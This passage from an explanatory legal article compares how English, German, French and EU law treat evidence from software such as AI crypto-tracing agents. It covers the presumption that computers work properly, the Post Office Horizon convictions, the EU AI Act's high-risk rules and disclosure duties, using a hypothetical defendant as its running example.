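If Daniel Marsh were on trial in London, the court would presume that the computer behind the trace had worked properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. In Germany or France, professional judges would have more freedom to decide what the trace proves, often with help from a court-appointed expert. EU law will add duties for the companies that sell some of these tools and the police who use them, but not before December 2027.

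### The presumption that the computer was working

English judges first applied the presumption that a machine was working properly to simple devices, such as speedometers, so that prosecutors did not need an engineer in every case. Parliament made computers an exception in section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a party relying on a computer's statement had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made it inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault was irrelevant to the result.

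In *R v Shephard* (1993), the country's highest court held that a witness need not be a computer expert to meet this requirement, and accepted a store detective's evidence that her shop's tills were working. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing section 69. It argued, among other things, that most computer errors are either obvious or come from wrong data, which a certificate about the machine would not reveal. Parliament repealed the section in a 1999 Act, and since 2000 the presumption has covered computers too.

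The defence can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have malfunctioned. The prosecution must then prove that it worked. But the signs of a malfunction would be in the vendor's fault reports and the agent's logs, which Marsh does not have. A court may refuse to order their disclosure unless he can first say what he thinks went wrong. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, said in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) that hidden flaws are very hard for a lone defendant to detect.

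The presumption that a computer was working properly does not establish that a tracing agent's answer is correct. Yu and Knottenbelt's agent usually picked the wrong deposit for swaps from bitcoin to ether, even though it was working as designed. Marsh's lawyer could therefore challenge the swap match without claiming a malfunction.

She may have a stronger argument against the label on address D. Under section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, if a machine's statement of fact depends on information a person supplied, a court cannot admit it as evidence of that fact unless someone proves the information was accurate. A label that an analyst typed into a database seems to be information of this kind.

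### What the Horizon error logs showed

From 1999, Fujitsu supplied Post Office branches with an accounting system called Horizon. The subpostmasters who ran the branches had to cover any shortfall it showed, and the Post Office prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, about 700 of them in prosecutions the Post Office brought itself.

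Seema Misra ran a Post Office branch in Surrey and was tried in 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. Before the trial, her lawyers repeatedly asked for Horizon's error records, and judges refused to halt the case. Days before the trial, a Post Office lawyer received a Fujitsu report about a bug that caused mismatches in the accounts of about 60 branches, but nobody gave the report to the defence. A jury convicted Misra, and she went to prison while pregnant.

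The records came out after 555 claimants sued the Post Office together. It had resisted handing over the Known Error Log, in which Fujitsu's engineers described faults and ways to work around them. In 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found from that log and thousands of fault reports that bugs could create false shortfalls and had done so many times. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing.

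The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. The statute left out cases brought by the Department for Work and Pensions, which prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters with the Post Office's support. In July 2026 the department was still being criticised for reviewing these cases slowly, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

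Some cases predate Horizon and involve Capture, an earlier program that ran from floppy disks. Lord Beamish, who campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the Post Office at first had no information about Capture, and that campaigners had to piece together how it worked with help from people who came forward (Parallel Parliament). The first Capture conviction, of a woman who had since died, was then on its way to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing the appeal.

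Some respondents to the government's 2025 consultation blamed the Horizon convictions on withheld evidence more than on faulty computers. Under the presumption, the Post Office did not have to prove Horizon reliable unless defendants raised a doubt, and the missing records kept them from raising one. Abolishing the presumption would help Marsh little if nobody had saved the agent's log.

### Where reform stands

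The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption between 21 January and 15 April 2025. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, including AI output, and to exclude material that a device merely records, such as text messages, photographs and phone extraction reports.

The agent's cluster and swap match would fall on the "generated" side of that line. A phone's extraction report would be exempt, but a language model's tidied-up version of it arguably should not be, since the tidying can alter the evidence.

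In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69, then withdrew the amendment. Her second amendment, in March, would have abolished the presumption but still admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew that too, after the justice minister, Baroness Levitt, offered new court rules instead.

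According to Parallel Parliament's *All 10 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 10th Mar 2026* (2026), Levitt estimated that 90 percent of criminal prosecutions rely on some computer evidence. She feared that defence lawyers would make prosecutors prove the reliability of every device, including the systems of foreign social media companies that British police cannot compel to give a statement. This is a serious objection to restoring section 69, but a weaker one to the March amendment, which let routine evidence through, although lawyers could still have raised challenges for tactical reasons. Baroness Kidron, another supporter of reform, had already used the prevalence of computer evidence to argue for change, asking how it can stay "above the law" if it is everywhere.

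Levitt promised safeguards and "enhanced disclosure" for cases in which computer-generated evidence could decide an issue. The swap match would qualify, because the case against Marsh fails without it. The draft that followed looks narrower. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) lists it under hearsay and describes it as encouraging compliance with existing admissibility conditions. The *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that the committee approved the draft, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate.

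The next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), mostly took effect on 5 October and did not change the part on hearsay. The presumption remained in force, and in September the ministry was still promising on its web page to summarise the responses to its consultation. The government that launched the consultation had by then left office.

### Is a tracing agent "high-risk" under the EU AI Act?

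The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. It does not bind police in England, which is outside the EU. Annex III of the Act lists several uses by or on behalf of law enforcement, including systems intended "to evaluate the reliability of evidence" in a criminal investigation or prosecution. Another entry covers profiling, the automated processing of personal data to assess things like a person's behaviour or finances.

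A tracing agent mostly finds evidence and joins it together, so its classification depends on what else it does and for whom.

| Task | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| Lists the payments out of address A for police | Probably not high-risk |
| Tells police how reliable the swap match is | High-risk, as evaluating evidence |
| Rates Marsh's transactions as suspicious for police | High-risk if this counts as profiling |
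| Analyses reports for a financial intelligence unit's administrative work | Not high-risk as law enforcement, according to the Act's preamble |
| Helps an exchange decide by itself whether to freeze an account | Outside the law enforcement entries |

The last row leaves a considerable gap for customers whose accounts an exchange freezes by mistake.

The Act exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a "preparatory task" for a human assessment. A vendor could argue that its agent only prepares leads. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Under the Act, a system's purpose also depends partly on the provider's sales material, so TRM Labs would find it harder to call its agent preparatory after advertising a "court-ready" report. A police force that turned a general-purpose model into a high-risk tracing agent could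 take on the provider's duties.

An agent that traces money and grades its own findings for police is probably high-risk, but one that only retrieves ledger entries probably is not, even though its omissions could do just as much damage.

### Logs, accuracy and automation bias

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Providers and the police forces using their systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. That is too short for a criminal case. Roman Sterlingov's trial began almost three years after his arrest, so a separate rule would have to require police to keep the logs until the end of any appeal. The Act also lists the minimum contents of a log for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, but it has no such list for evidence tools, so a provider might comply without recording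 which branches its agent did not explore.

Systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and their instructions must state it. The Act sets no minimum and does not specify which measure is relevant, so a vendor could state a false-positive rate and omit precision.

The Act's article on human oversight requires providers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can remain aware of automation bias, understand the system's limits, and disregard or override its output. Police must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Awareness alone may not help much if seeing a machine's result lowers people's standard for a match, as it did in the experiment by Howard and colleagues. The Act requires two people to confirm a remote biometric identification, with exceptions for law enforcement, but it does not require a second reviewer for a trace.

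None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July. The rules for the uses in Annex III will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

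Agents already on sale may have longer to comply. Under the 2024 text, a system that reaches the market before the rules apply is exempt from most of them until its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the amendment clarified who benefits from this grace period.

Once the rules apply, a person seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask for an explanation of the system's role, subject to exceptions in other laws. The Act does not tell courts to exclude evidence from a system that breaks the Act's rules, so a judge would have to decide how the breach affects the trace.

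### Judges who weigh evidence freely

Many continental courts have no separate *Daubert* hearing like the one on Reactor. Under section 261 of Germany's Code of Criminal Procedure, the court decides according to its free conviction, based on everything it heard at trial. Article 427 of the French code generally allows any kind of proof and lets judges decide by personal conviction, but they may rely only on evidence that the parties could discuss in court.

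Judges' freedom to assess evidence has limits. Both countries exclude some unlawfully obtained evidence, and a German court must give written reasons that an appeal court can check for gaps and faulty logic. If the judges relied on an expert's trace, they would normally have to set out the facts it started from and how the expert reached the conclusion. A judgment that said only that "the software identified the defendant" would be open to challenge on appeal.

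A German court must also look for the truth on its own initiative, so it could order a search of the other payouts even if Marsh's lawyer had not thought of it. The court chooses its expert and directs the expert's work. In France, the defence can ask an investigating judge to change the expert's questions or add a second expert.

Those questions matter because a request to confirm the path to Marsh could produce a trace as one-sided as the one in *Storm*. A court-appointed expert has less reason to favour one side than a witness paid by the prosecution, but may use the same vendor's database and repeat its false label. Judges may also defer more readily to their own expert than to a party's.

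Lord Arbuthnot gave the House of Lords a simpler account of French and German law, according to Parallel Parliament. Citing a letter from the minister, he said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to pass formal tests. Levitt said the comparisons needed more work. The description of Germany fits speed cameras, which an official institute tests, much better than it fits tracing software.

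The European Court of Human Rights sets a minimum standard for Britain and the continent. In *Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), Turkish courts had convicted a teacher largely because intelligence data indicated that he used ByLock, a messaging app they associated with a banned group. The Court found his trial unfair, partly because he had no real opportunity to challenge the data and the judges had not answered his doubts about it. Those doubts were reasonable, since Turkish prosecutors had already acknowledged that other apps had redirected the phones of more than 11,000 people to ByLock's servers without their knowledge. The ruling does not give every defendant an absolute right to raw data, but a court that refuses to disclose the data needs other safeguards.

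### What Marsh's lawyers would receive

In England, prosecutors must disclose unused material that might reasonably weaken their case or help the defence. Police must also follow reasonable lines of inquiry that point away from the suspect. In this case, that should include examining the swap service's other payouts.

German defence lawyers can normally read the whole case file. In a 2020 speeding case, Germany's Constitutional Court held that a fair trial can also require access to relevant measurement data that the authorities hold outside the file. The same reasoning could apply to an agent's log.

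| Record | England | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange X's reply | Prosecutors serve it as evidence | In the case file | Prosecutors disclose it if they will use it at trial |
| Four runs that did not reach Marsh | Disclosed, because they may help him | Should be in the file | Disclosed under *Brady* if they could affect the outcome |
| The agent's full log | Disclosed if it meets the test for unused material | Probably available on request if relevant | Available if material to preparing the defence |
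| The vendor's private clustering rules | Police may have to ask for them; a court can summon some third-party material | The court can seek them for its expert | A court can order disclosure with restrictions, as in *Sterlingov* |

An English prosecutor might have to examine thousands of transfers before deciding what to disclose. In *Independent Review of Disclosure and Fraud Offences*, Jarvis (2026) committed the government to modernising the disclosure system after a review that made 45 recommendations. The reforms will give prosecutors AI tools, according to Law360's *AI Disclosure Reforms May Shift UK Fraud Fight Tactics*. If such a tool missed the payout that cleared Marsh, his lawyers might never learn that police had a record of it.

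The vendor's rules would be the hardest record to get in either European country. TRM Labs and Chainalysis are American companies, and a court in London or Berlin may need help from US authorities to compel them to hand over records. Police could avoid some of the resulting delay by requiring, as a condition of buying the software, access to the rules, the source of each label and the fault reports.
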